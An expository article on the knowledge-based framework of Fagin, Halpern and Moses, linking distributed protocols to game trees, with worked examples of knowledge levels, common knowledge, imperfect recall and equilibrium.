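# Knowledge in games played by distributed protocols: local states, message chains and equilibrium

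## Protocols, runs and game trees

A distributed protocol is a set of rules by which several parties decide what to do next, each using only its own inputs and the messages it receives. Banks use such protocols to settle payments, and computers on a network use them to agree on the contents of a shared file. The right action for one party often depends on what the others have seen, such as whether a request arrived and whether its sender knows that it did.

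Two fields study situations of this kind. Distributed computing, a branch of computer science, studies whether a protocol achieves its goal when messages are lost, machines crash and clocks show different times. Game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decision-makers, examines whether each party would want to follow the rules, given what it might gain by breaking them.

Distributed computing and game theory use different vocabularies for largely the same object, a branching set of possible courses of events that each participant sees only in part. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) sets out a framework that covers both. The framework borrows from epistemic logic, the formal study of statements such as "Ann knows that Bob received the message". In it, what a party knows depends only on its local state, which is all the information available to it at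 a given moment.

### Where the framework came from

The logical analysis of knowledge goes back at least to Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka published its first book-length treatment, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962. According to Fagin and colleagues, philosophers mostly considered a single knower and argued over which axioms suited it. Computer scientists came to the subject because they already talked about protocols in terms of knowledge. For example, a protocol designer will say that once the sender has the acknowledgement, it knows the packet arrived and can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, pointed out that designers reasoned this way informally but left knowledge out of their proofs, which became hard-to-follow combinatorial arguments.

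Their remedy was to identify a distributed system with the set of all its possible executions, and to define knowledge over that set. They presented the idea at a conference in 1984, six years before the journal version, and Stanley Rosenschein developed a similar framework at about the same time. The journal paper won the *1997 Gödel Prize* (1997). In its announcement, SIGACT, the computing-theory group of the Association for Computing Machinery, singled out the step from informal talk of "knowing" to a rigorous mathematical definition. The paper also won the *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2009).

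Joseph Halpern then brought the framework to game theorists in a 1997 journal article, *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, and an invited talk at the Games 2000 meeting in Bilbao. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, which grew out of the talk, Halpern (2018) argued that standard game trees mark which positions a player cannot tell apart but do not make clear where the player's information comes from. He proposed describing games as computer scientists describe systems, so that the modeller has to write down what each player has seen and remembered.

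### Runs, protocols and contexts

In a simple example, Ann learns a bit v. If v = 1, she sends Bob one message, and if v = 0, she sends nothing. Bob acknowledges the message if he receives it. The channel may lose the message or the acknowledgement. For simplicity, we assume that a message either arrives in the round it is sent or never arrives.

Computer scientists call Ann and Bob processes or agents, and game theorists call them players. At every moment, each is in some local state. Ann's local state consists of the value of v, whether she has sent her message, and whether she has received an acknowledgement. In poker, a local state might hold a player's cards, the bets so far, and anything the player has noticed about the others' style of play. The environment's state holds any other relevant information that is not part of a player's local state, such as messages in transit or whether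 a line is working. A global state is a tuple (s_e, s_1, ..., s_n), where s_e is the environment's state and s_i is player i's local state.

A run r is one complete execution, formally a function that assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, .... A point (r, m) is the run r at time m, and r_i(m) is player i's local state there. Round m is the interval between time m − 1 and time m. A system is a nonempty set of runs. This definition assumes little, so it fits a computer network as well as a card game, where a run is one deal followed by one sequence of bets and discards.

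Protocols generate the runs. A protocol for player i is a function from i's local states to actions, or to probability distributions over actions if the player randomises. Fagin and colleagues also allow a protocol to leave several actions open without attaching probabilities. The function takes local states, not global ones, so if Ann is in the same local state in two different situations, her protocol must prescribe the same thing in both, even if acting differently would help her.

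A joint protocol, one for each player, does not settle what happens, because the same rules play out differently on a good line and a bad one. The remainder is the context, which Fagin and colleagues define by four components:

- a set G_0 of possible initial global states;
- a protocol P_e for the environment, which covers matters such as which messages the channel delivers;
- a transition function τ, which gives the next global state for every combination of simultaneous actions;
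- an admissibility condition Ψ on whole runs.

A run is consistent with a joint protocol in a context if it starts in G_0, satisfies Ψ, and reaches each new state by applying τ to actions that the players' protocols and P_e allow in the current state. The system that represents the protocol in that context is the set of all consistent runs.

The condition Ψ is for requirements that no single step can violate. Fagin and colleagues illustrate it with the bit-transmission problem, which is similar to Ann and Bob's. A sender repeats its bit every round until it receives an acknowledgement, and the receiver sends acknowledgements forever, starting the round after it gets the bit. The channel can lose any message, so in one possible run it loses every copy of the bit. A fairness condition excludes that run by requiring that a message sent infinitely often eventually arrives. Excluding it is reasonable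 if every message has at least some fixed positive chance of arriving, independently from round to round, because the set of fair runs then has probability one.

Ann sends only once, so a fairness condition would not guarantee delivery, and Ψ can admit every run. G_0 contains two states, one for each value of v. Ann sends a message in the first round if v = 1, Bob acknowledges it in the second round if he has received it, and the environment delivers or loses each message, which gives four runs. The exchange is over by time 2, when the players' local states are as follows.

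| Run | What happens | Ann's final local state | Bob's final local state |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | v = 0, nothing sent | v = 0; sent nothing; received nothing | received nothing; sent nothing |
| r2 | v = 1, message lost | v = 1; sent message; received nothing | received nothing; sent nothing |
| r3 | v = 1, message received, acknowledgement lost | v = 1; sent message; received nothing | received message; sent acknowledgement |
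| r4 | v = 1, both received | v = 1; sent message; received acknowledgement | received message; sent acknowledgement |

Ann ends in the same local state in r2 and r3, where she sent her message and heard nothing back. Bob ends in one local state in r1 and r2 and in another in r3 and r4.

The table depends on two modelling choices that it does not show, one about time and one about memory. Ann and Bob both have a clock, so the time is part of every local state, and if Bob has received nothing, he can tell whether a message could still arrive. A system in which every player can always tell the time is synchronous. Halpern observes that game theorists assume synchrony in essentially all games; much of distributed computing, however, studies what happens without it. A player has perfect recall if its current local state determines the whole sequence of local states it has passed through. Ann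 and Bob have perfect recall because their states only accumulate information. In systems that focus on communication, modellers often guarantee perfect recall by defining a process's local state as a complete record of its initial state, every message it has sent or received, and its own internal actions.

The modeller has to make these choices with some care. In the bit-transmission problem, Fagin and colleagues leave the number of times the sender has sent the bit out of its state, since their analysis doesn't use it. The sender still has perfect recall under the definition, because its state never contained the count. They describe representing a system well as "far more of an art than a science".

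### Game trees and equilibrium

Game theorists draw the same sort of situation as a tree. Each internal node is a position in which some player has to move, and each edge leading out of it is an action that player could take. A history is a sequence of actions from the root, and it leads to exactly one node, so histories and nodes are interchangeable. A terminal history ends at a leaf and describes one complete play. Every leaf carries a payoff for each player, a number that measures how good that outcome is for that player. Chance events go to a fictitious player whom game theorists call nature. (In distributed computing "history" often means one process's own record, which is a local state and not a node.)

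An information set is a set of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with two games that differ only in whether player 2 sees player 1's move. In both, player 1 chooses a1 or a2, and player 2 then chooses b1 or b2. Player 2's two nodes lie in separate information sets if she sees the first move, and in a single set, drawn as an oval around both nodes, if she does not. A player must have the same actions available at every node of an information set, since otherwise she could use the difference to tell the nodes apart.

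A strategy specifies what a player does at each of her information sets. Player 2 has four deterministic strategies if she sees the first move, because she can answer a1 and a2 separately, and two if she does not. Halpern and Moses (2014), in *A Procedural Characterization of Solution Concepts in Games*, distinguish two ways to randomise. A player with a behavioural strategy randomises independently at each information set, while a player with a mixed strategy randomises once, at the start, to pick a deterministic strategy.

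A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Halpern and Moses use a small game that shows how this works. One player picks Top or Bottom and the other, at the same moment, picks Left or Right. The payoffs, row player's first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bottom | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top and Left give both players 3, but this is not an equilibrium, since the row player would get 4 by switching to Bottom. Bottom and Left is an equilibrium, because the row player would fall from 4 to 3 by switching, and the column player from 1 to 0. By symmetry, Top and Right is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin and gets 2 on average.

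In a game with several moves, Nash equilibrium does not require players to act optimally at positions that the profile never reaches, so a threat that nobody would carry out can sustain an equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium adds beliefs consistent with the profile and requires each player to respond best, given those beliefs, at every information set, including those the profile never reaches.

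### Protocols as strategies

Halpern writes, "Essentially, a protocol is just a strategy". If the environment's state records the sequence of actions so far, each environment state is a node of the game tree, and the rest of the translation between protocols and games follows.

| Distributed computing | Game theory |
|---|---|
| environment's state (the actions so far) | history, or node |
| run | play, or terminal history |
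| local state | information set |
| protocol | strategy |
| randomised protocol | behavioural strategy |
| joint protocol | strategy profile |
| environment's protocol | nature's strategy |

The third line holds only if the modeller chooses local states that match the information sets. In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, Halpern and Moses call a context "standard" only when the two match. In other contexts, a player can have more information than the tree shows. There is no line for payoffs. A modeller can record them in the final states, but problems in distributed computing usually come with a specification that every run has to meet, regardless of the parties' preferences.

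In the game tree for the Ann and Bob example, nature first chooses v. If v = 0, Ann stays silent and the play ends at the leaf r1. If v = 1, Ann sends her message, and nature either loses it, which ends the play at r2, or delivers it. If nature delivers it, Bob sends an acknowledgement. The play then ends at r3 if nature loses the acknowledgement and at r4 if nature delivers it.

This tree contains only what happens when Ann and Bob follow the protocol, so neither has a choice in it. To analyse incentives, we have to add their choices. Suppose Ann can send her message or stay silent whatever v is, and Bob can acknowledge or not once a message has reached him. Each value of v then leads to five possible endings: Ann is silent, the message gets lost, Bob receives it and does not reply, the reply gets lost, or the reply arrives. The full tree has ten leaves, four of which can be reached when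 both follow the protocol.

If the system contains only the four runs of the protocol, Bob knows that v = 1 when he receives a message. In the full game tree, his information set after receiving a message has two nodes, one for each value of v, because Ann might have sent it when the protocol required her to stay silent. Bob has seen the same thing in both cases, so what he can conclude depends on which runs the analyst includes in the system.

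## Knowledge and possibility computed from local states

The definition of knowledge uses only a player's local state and the set of runs in the system. Player i knows a fact φ at the point (r, m), written K_i φ, if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system where i has the same local state, that is, where r′_i(m′) = r_i(m). Player i considers φ possible, written M_i φ, if φ is true at one or more of these points. So M_i φ holds exactly when i does not know that φ is false, and logicians call M_i the dual of K_i. A fact is anything that is either true or false at each point, including a statement about knowledge, so the operators can be nested. For example, K_A K_B(v = 1) means that Ann knows that Bob knows that v = 1.

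The definition ascribes knowledge from outside, so the player need not reflect on anything. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, applies it to a bed lamp's switch. A switch in the off position knows that the lamp is dark. If the system contains a run in which the bulb has burnt out, however, a switch in the on position does not know that the lamp is lit. Ann and Bob's knowledge also depends on which runs the system contains. If their channel never lost a message, only r1 and r4 would remain, and Bob, having received nothing by time 2, would know that v = 0. With all four runs in the system, he sees the same thing but does not know that v = 0.

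### The four runs

Ann and Bob have clocks, so we only need to compare the four points at time 2. At that time, Ann cannot tell r2 from r3, and Bob cannot tell r1 from r2 or r3 from r4.

| At time 2 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| K_A(v = 1) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| K_B(v = 1) | no | no | yes | yes |
| K_A K_B(v = 1) | no | no | no | yes |
| K_B K_A K_B(v = 1) | no | no | no | no |

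In r3, Bob knows that v = 1. Ann does not know that he knows, because her local state is the same as in r2, where he does not know it. In r4, she receives Bob's acknowledgement, so she knows that he knows. Bob cannot tell whether it arrived, so in r4 he still considers r3 possible, and K_B K_A K_B(v = 1) fails.

The possibility operators give the following values for the same runs.

| At time 2 | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
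|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_A(v = 0) | yes | no | no | no |
| M_A(v = 1) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| M_B(v = 0) | yes | yes | no | no |
| M_B(v = 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| M_A K_B(v = 1) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| M_B K_A K_B(v = 1) | no | no | yes | yes |

A player who considers both φ and its negation possible does not know whether φ is true. Bob does not know v in r1 and r2, but Ann always knows it because it is part of her local state.

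Some protocols have to preserve ignorance of this kind. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives a card problem as an example. Alice and Betty draw three cards each from a pack of seven, and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's hands, but Eve hears everything they say. There is a protocol after which Alice and Betty know the whole deal, but for every card Eve does not hold, she considers it possible that Alice has it and possible that Betty has it.

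### The S5 properties and what they cost

Two points are indistinguishable to player i if i has the same local state at both. Because this relation is an equality of local states, it is reflexive (every point is indistinguishable from itself), symmetric (if x is indistinguishable from y, then y is from x) and transitive (if x is indistinguishable from y and y from z, then x is from z). A relation with these three features is an equivalence relation, and it sorts the points into separate classes. Whether K_i φ holds depends only on the class, so it holds either throughout a class or nowhere in it. Five properties follow:

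- What a player knows is true (K_i φ implies φ), because the current point belongs to its own class.
- Players know what they know (K_i φ implies K_i K_i φ). If K_i φ holds at one point of a class, it holds at all of them, which is what K_i K_i φ requires.
- Players know what they do not know (¬K_i φ implies K_i ¬K_i φ, where ¬ means "not"). If K_i φ fails at one point of a class, it fails at all of them.
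- If a player knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, the player knows ψ, because both φ and the implication are true throughout the class.
- If φ is true at every point of the system, every player knows φ at every point.

Logicians call these the S5 properties, after the axiom system S5. Fagin and colleagues show that any other law of the operators K_i that holds for all equivalence relations follows from them. Particular kinds of system can obey further laws. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, found that the properties of knowledge depend, sometimes subtly, on assumptions about the system, such as whether it is deterministic.

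An equivalence relation suits a player whose possibilities depend only on the information it has, which is not always true of people. Fagin and colleagues imagine a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs, although nothing he has seen rules it out. If the son does take them, the actual situation is not among those Fred considers possible, so the relation is not reflexive and Fred has a false belief.

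The last two properties in the list are the problematic ones, and they hold however the relation is changed, because they come from defining knowledge as truth at a set of points. Together they make every player logically omniscient, meaning that a player knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation. Suppose Bob receives a 600-digit number and knows that it is the product of two primes. The number determines its prime factors, so they are the same at every point where Bob has received it. By the definition he knows them, although he may have no practical way to find them. Similarly, a player who holds an encrypted message and a public key that together determine the plaintext knows the plaintext.

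The definition does not take computation into account. If a player does not know φ, no amount of computing will help, because its information is compatible with φ being false. If the player does know φ, its information is sufficient to establish φ, but it may not be able to do the computation. Fagin and colleagues therefore define a separate notion, algorithmic knowledge, under which a player knows only what its own algorithm can establish. The difference matters a great deal for protocols that rest on cryptography, but very little for Ann and Bob, who can work out everything in the tables by comparing four runs.

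### What a group knows

Coordination usually depends on what the players know about each other, and four operators describe this for a group:

- E φ, "everyone knows φ", holds if K_i φ holds for every player i in the group.
- E^k φ applies E k times. E² φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ.
- C φ, "φ is common knowledge", holds if E^k φ holds for every k ≥ 1.
- D φ, "φ is distributed knowledge", holds if φ is true at every point that no member of the group can rule out. It is what the members would know if they pooled their information.

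In the paper that introduced the framework, Halpern and Moses arrange these kinds of group knowledge in a hierarchy, with C φ at the top, then E^k φ for decreasing k down to E φ, then "someone knows φ", and finally D φ. Each level implies the ones below it. The levels coincide if all the players read one shared memory and know nothing else. In a network where each machine has its own memory, they are all different.

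The four runs show that one level of knowledge can hold without the next. In r2, Ann knows that v = 1 and Bob does not, so someone knows it but not everyone. In r3, E(v = 1) holds, but E²(v = 1) fails because Ann does not know that Bob knows. In r4, E²(v = 1) holds, but E³(v = 1) fails because Bob does not know whether his acknowledgement arrived. Distributed knowledge can include facts that no individual knows. In r3, Ann considers r2 and r3 possible, and Bob considers r3 and r4 possible. Together they could work out that the run is r3 and that the channel lost the acknowledgement, which neither of them knows.

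There is a quicker test for common knowledge that avoids checking infinitely many levels. Draw a line between two points if some player in the group cannot tell them apart. Then E^k φ holds at a point if φ is true at every point within k steps, and C φ holds if φ is true at every point that a path of any length can reach. For Ann and Bob at time 2, the lines join the runs in a row:

r1 — (Bob) — r2 — (Ann) — r3 — (Bob) — r4

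The only run with v = 0 is r1. It is three steps from r4, so E²(v = 1) holds in r4 but E³(v = 1) does not. Since every run is reachable from every other, v = 1 is never common knowledge at time 2. Only facts true in all four runs, such as "if Bob has received a message, then v = 1", are common knowledge.

A player can need a particular level of the hierarchy in order to act, as in the muddy children puzzle. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but its own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child can tell if its own forehead is muddy. If the children reason perfectly and answer truthfully and simultaneously, none can tell the first k − 1 times, and all the muddy children can tell at the k-th question.

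The father's announcement has an effect even when k, the number of muddy children, is at least 2 and every child can already see that somebody is muddy. If k = 2, each muddy child sees mud on the other, so everyone knows that at least one child is muddy. But each muddy child thinks that she may be clean, in which case the other sees no mud, so not everyone knows that everyone knows the fact. Halpern and Moses show that with k muddy children, E^(k−1) of the fact holds before the announcement but E^k does not, and that the muddy children need E^k to work out their own state. The announcement makes the fact common knowledge, so E^m of the fact holds for every m. Without the announcement, the children would answer "no" forever.

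### Partitions and beliefs

Game theorists usually work with an equivalent formulation that Robert Aumann introduced in 1976. A player's equivalence classes form a partition of the set of states, which divides it into non-overlapping cells. Aumann works with events, which are sets of states, and has no need of logical formulas. A player knows an event e at a state if the player's cell there lies entirely inside e. At time 2, the two partitions are:

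- Ann: {r1}, {r2, r3}, {r4}
- Bob: {r1, r2}, {r3, r4}

The event "v = 1" is {r2, r3, r4}. It contains Ann's cells {r2, r3} and {r4}, so she knows it in those three runs. It contains only one of Bob's cells, {r3, r4}, so he knows it only in those two. For common knowledge we use the finest partition that is coarser than both Ann's and Bob's, which Aumann calls the meet. Here it has a single cell containing all four runs. For distributed knowledge we use the join, the coarsest partition that is finer than both, which here puts every run in its own cell. Fagin and colleagues prove that the two formulations agree on every formula.

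A partition determines which runs a player considers possible but not how likely they are. To add probabilities, Halpern and Moses, in their work on knowledge-based programs, give each player a prior distribution over runs. At the point (r, m), player i conditions the prior on the set of runs that pass through a point where i has the same local state as at (r, m). Player i believes φ, written B_i φ, if φ has probability 1 after this conditioning.

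Suppose v is 1 with probability 1/2 and the channel loses each message independently with probability 1/10. The runs r1 to r4 then have probabilities 0.5, 0.05, 0.045 and 0.405. If Ann has sent her message and heard nothing, she assigns probability 0.045/0.095 = 9/19, or about 0.47, to Bob having received it. If Bob has received nothing, he assigns probability 0.05/0.55 = 1/11 to v = 1. All four runs have positive probability, so a fact has probability 1 in a cell only if it is true throughout the cell, and B_i therefore coincides with K_i.

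Knowledge and belief differ if the prior rules out a run that is still in the system. Suppose Ann and Bob are certain at the start that the channel never loses a message, so that r2 and r3 have probability 0. When Bob receives nothing, he believes that v = 0, which is false in r2, so the truth property fails for B_i. The introspection properties still hold at any local state with positive probability, since B_i φ depends only on the local state and a player there never believes a contradiction. Ann's local state in r2 and r3, however, has probability 0, so the prior cannot be conditioned on it, and by the definition she believes nothing there. Sequential equilibrium has to specify beliefs at such states separately.

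### What a player must know before it acts

The specification of a protocol rarely mentions knowledge. For example, a cash machine must pay only customers with good credit. Suppose it loses its connection to the bank, and Alice, who has good credit, asks for cash. Moses points out that the machine has to refuse her, because if it paid her, it would also pay a customer without credit whose request looked the same. So the machine must know that a customer's credit is good before it pays, although the specification requires only that the credit be good.

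If φ is true whenever player i performs an action α, then i knows φ whenever i performs α. Moses calls this general statement the knowledge of preconditions principle. It applies when i's local state determines whether i performs α, as it does if i follows a deterministic protocol and can move at every step.

To prove this, suppose that i performs α at the point (r, m) without knowing φ. By the definition of knowledge, there is a point (r′, m′) where i has the same local state and φ is false. The local state determines whether i performs α, so i also performs α at (r′, m′). This contradicts the assumption that φ is true whenever i performs α.

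The proof uses nothing about clocks, channels or failures, so the principle holds in every system. It also shows where randomisation causes a problem. Suppose a player tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button. "The player is pressing the button" is true whenever the player presses it, but the player's local state before the toss doesn't determine whether it will be true. For conditions about what has already happened, the principle still holds as long as the toss is independent of everything else. If the player might press the button in a given local state, they might press it at every point with that local state, so the condition has to be true at all of those points.

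Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022), in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*, use the principle to turn a task into a question about knowledge. A source starts with a bit, and another process must set a variable to 1 in the run where the bit is 1 and nothing fails, but never when the bit is 0. By the principle, the process must know that the bit is 1 before it sets the variable. Knowledge is also enough, because what a process knows is true, so solving the task is the same as getting the process to know that the bit is 1.

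When actions must happen in a certain order, the agents need nested knowledge. Suppose Bob may press a button only if v = 1, and Ann may press hers only after Bob has pressed his. Bob must know that v = 1. Ann must know that Bob has pressed, and since he presses only when he knows that v = 1, she must know that he knows it. By the first table, she can press at time 2 only in r4. If Bob could press a second button only after Ann had pressed hers, he would need K_B K_A K_B(v = 1), which holds in none of the runs. Actions that must be simultaneous require common knowledge, which Halpern and Moses proved unattainable when delivery is not guaranteed.

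### Favourable odds

Equilibrium does not impose this kind of requirement. Suppose that at time 2 Ann can place a bet that pays her 3 if Bob has received her message and costs her 1 if he has not. If she has heard nothing back, she assigns probability 9/19 to his having it, so her expected payoff from betting is (9 × 3 − 10 × 1)/19 ≈ 0.89. Betting is therefore her best response in both r2 and r3, although she loses in r2. The principle still holds, but it does not require Ann to know that Bob has the message, because she also bets when he does not.

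In general, a player who gains a if φ is true and loses b if it is false should act when the probability of φ exceeds b/(a + b). For Ann's bet this threshold is 1/4. If she stood to lose 297, it would be 0.99, and she would bet only after an acknowledgement. A heavy enough penalty makes a best response resemble a correctness requirement, but for any finite penalty, acting is still the best response at some probabilities below 1. A player who always plays a best response must still know that no other action has a higher expected payoff. The player can tell this from the local state, which determines the player's probabilities.

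Some correctness requirements are probabilistic. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) gives an example in which Alice and Bob should fire together, over a channel that loses each message with probability 0.1. If Alice's flag is set, she sends Bob two messages in the first round and fires in the third, regardless of what she hears from him. In the second round, Bob sends "Yes" if he has received at least one message and "No" otherwise, and he fires in the third round only if he sent "Yes". The specification requires that when Alice fires, Bob also fires with probability at least 0.95. The protocol achieves 0.99, since the channel loses both messages with probability 0.01.

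Yet in 0.9% of the runs in which she fires, Alice has received "No" and fires although she is certain that Bob will not. Zamir and Moses prove that this is allowed as long as her beliefs are high enough on average. If the condition and the action are independent given the local state, as they always are for a deterministic action, then when the player acts, its expected degree of belief in the condition equals the probability that the condition holds. Here Alice receives "Yes" with probability 0.891 and is then certain that Bob will fire. Bob's reply is lost with probability 0.1, and her degree of belief is then 0.99. She receives "No" with probability 0.009, and her degree of belief is then 0. The average is 0.891 + 0.099 = 0.99.

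Therefore, if the condition holds with probability 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the player's degree of belief in it when acting is at least 1 − ε. The player's belief may still be below the threshold in the specification almost every time the player acts. Zamir and Moses construct systems in which the belief is slightly below the threshold in nearly all runs and equal to 1 in the rest.

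A best response must be optimal in each local state that occurs with positive probability, so good choices in some states cannot make up for a bad choice in another. If Alice's payoff is lower when she fires alone than when she doesn't fire, she gains by not firing after a "No", and the protocol is not a Nash equilibrium even though it meets its specification.

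## When information sets and local states differ

In the Ann and Bob example, we started from the players' local states and worked out which runs each player could not tell apart. Game theorists usually draw the information sets as part of the game instead, and read a player's knowledge off the drawing. In most textbook games the two methods agree, but a player may have information that the drawing leaves out, such as which strategy she is following. The drawing also covers every course of play the rules allow, whereas someone analysing a protocol often considers only the runs in which everyone follows it.

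### Standard contexts

Player i's equivalence classes can serve as information sets, and Halpern notes that we then don't have to specify the sets separately. The classes also include points where i has no move. For example, Ann cannot tell r2 from r3 at time 2, although she has no moves left by then. If we keep only the points where i moves, we get the information sets that a game theorist would draw.

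To turn a game tree into a system, the modeller must choose the local states, and the simplest choice is the information set itself. Halpern and Moses call a context for a game standard if every local state is a pair (s, I), where s is the player's initial state and I is her current information set. The context is not standard if the local state holds more than this pair, for instance a list of the strategies the player has used so far. Keeping such a list makes no difference in most games, but it does in some games where players forget.

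### A player who forgets

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a game with one player. Nature moves left or right, each with probability 1/2, and the player sees the move. She can then stop (S) or continue (B). If she continues, she forgets what nature did and has to choose L or R. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, give the game these payoffs:

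| Nature's move | Stop | Continue, then L | Continue, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The player is at node x1 if nature has moved left and at x2 if it has moved right. Continuing takes her from x1 to x3 or from x2 to x4. The nodes x3 and x4 form one information set, X, so a strategy must prescribe the same action at both. That leaves eight deterministic strategies, and the best two are:

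- f: stop at x1, continue at x2, and play R at X. The expected payoff is (2 + 4)/2 = 3.
- f′: continue at x1, stop at x2, and play L at X. The expected payoff is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

Always stopping yields 2, and the other strategies yield 0.5 or less. Randomising does not help either, because Piccione and Rubinstein prove that some deterministic strategy does at least as well as any behavioural one when no information set contains two nodes of the same play. So f is optimal before the game starts.

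Now suppose nature moves left. At x1, f gives the player 2, but if she switches to f′ she gets 3. If she switches at x1 and keeps to f at x2, her expected payoff is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, which is more than any strategy can give her. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the player never gains by revising it during play. For a player with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal exactly when it is time consistent, but here the optimal strategy is not.

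To get 3.5, the player has to play L at x3 and R at x4, which no function from information sets to actions allows. According to Halpern, she can do this only if she remembers which strategy she is using. Her local state is then (f′, X) at x3 and (f, X) at x4, so she knows which node she is at, even though the tree puts both in one information set. A player who can switch strategies and remember the switch can simulate perfect recall. Halpern adds that, strictly, switching should then count as an action in the game.

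If the player instead commits to f at the start, remembers it and cannot switch, she gets 3 on average. If she reaches X, she can infer that she is at x4, because f stops at x1.

She might also forget her strategy. With these payoffs that does no harm, because at X she can work out again that f was the best plan and play R. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs at x4 to −6 for L and 3 for R, so that f and f′ both yield 2.5. A player at X who has forgotten which one she chose cannot tell whether to play L or R. Tossing a coin there would give her −1.5 on average, so a prudent player might stop at both x1 and x2 and take 2.

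The inconsistency disappears under each of these assumptions, but the tree does not show which one holds. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) agreed that whether a player recalls her strategy is crucial. They also took up an objection from Pierpaolo Battigalli, who asked how the player at x1 could plan to change what she does at X, where she cannot observe that she has deviated. They answered with the example of an officer in the field who may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer but can still tell him whether to fire.

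An artillery officer who knows how the field officer makes decisions can infer something about the enemy's position from the order to fire. In the game, a player who remembers f′ rather than f can likewise infer nature's move if she knows when she would have switched.

### Which runs count

Ann and Bob's protocol has four runs, and their full game tree has ten. The table compares what they know in each system when a message or an acknowledgement arrives.

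| | Four runs of the protocol | All ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has a message: K_B(Ann sent it) | yes | yes |
| Bob has a message: K_B(v = 1) | yes | no |
| Ann has an acknowledgement: K_A(Bob has the message) | yes | yes |
| Ann has an acknowledgement: K_A K_B(v = 1) | yes | no |

In the larger system, players keep only the knowledge that follows from what the channel and the rules allow. A message reaches Bob only if Ann has sent it, whatever her strategy, but unless she follows her protocol, the message doesn't guarantee that v = 1. Adding runs can never give a player more knowledge of how events went, because a fact must then be true at more points to be known, though it can let a player know that someone doesn't know a fact. With all ten runs in the system, Bob never knows that v = 1, and Ann knows that he doesn't.

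Restricting the system to the runs of a protocol therefore has the same effect as making the protocol common knowledge among the players. In the forgetting game, for instance, the system that f generates has only two runs, and neither passes through x3. So at X the player knows that she is at x4, even if her local state contains only X.

This matters because testing whether a protocol is an equilibrium requires considering runs in which someone breaks it. Suppose a message costs Ann 1 to send, and Bob pays her 10 whenever he receives one, because he takes it to mean that v = 1. The channel loses a message with probability 1/10. If v = 0, Ann gets 0 by staying silent and 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 on average by sending, so the protocol is not an equilibrium. If her message arrives, Bob pays her 10 even though v = 0, because he is in the local state in which, according to the four-run system, he knows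 that v = 1. This is consistent with the definition of knowledge, since that system does not include the run in which Ann cheats.

Suppose that Ann also has to pay 20 if Bob receives a message when v = 0. Sending when v = 0 then gives her 0.9 × (10 − 20) − 1 = −10 on average, so silence is better. If v = 1, sending still gives her 8. Following the protocol is now a best response for Ann, which gives the analyst a reason to leave out the other runs. Bob's knowledge in equilibrium always takes Ann's strategy as given, and under that strategy the message implies that v = 1.

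In their work on game solutions, Halpern and Moses keep all the runs, one for each terminal history, and use the prior to represent the strategies. If Bob's prior comes from the protocol, the runs in which Ann sends a message with v = 0 have probability 0. When he receives a message, B_B(v = 1) holds, but K_B(v = 1) does not. Beliefs can also include a little doubt about the strategy. If v is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and Ann cheats with probability ε when v = 0, a message raises the probability of v = 1 to 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.91 for ε = 0.1. The loss rate cancels because it is the same in both cases.

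### Logics of known strategies

Logicians who combine knowledge with strategies must also choose between an informed semantics, in which all the strategies are common knowledge, and an uninformed semantics, in which players do not know each other's strategies. Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*, observe that most works adopt one of the two without mentioning it.

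Uninformed players do not know even their own strategies. They consider it possible that they are in a play where they act against their strategy, as Maubert and Murano (2018) explain in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*. Maubert and Murano let players remember their own actions, and show that this is equivalent to knowing their own strategies if nobody changes strategy or observations during play. The equivalence fails for players who forget their observations. In the forgetting game, the player has played B whether she is at x3 or x4, so remembering her action does not help her tell the two apart, but remembering her strategy f does.

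Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, make each player's strategy a component of the global state, alongside the local states. They write σ(i) for player i's strategy and allow it wherever a player's name can stand. So D_{i, σ(j)} φ means that φ follows from player i's local state together with player j's strategy. In Ann and Bob's ten runs, K_B(v = 1) is never true when Bob receives a message, but D_{B, σ(A)}(v = 1) is true if Ann is following her protocol. Similarly, a player at X who is using f does not know from X alone that she is at x4, but D_{i, σ(i)}(she is at x4) is true. An analyst can therefore express both readings of knowledge as formulas and compare them in one system.

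Sierra Miranda and Studer's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) presents a logic that can specify who knows whose strategy, who knows that they know it, and so on. It does this with an information perspective, which is a set of sequences of players. If the set contains the sequence ba, b knows a's strategy, and if it contains aba, a knows that b knows a's strategy. A player considers a situation possible if it fits everything the player has observed and every strategy the player knows.

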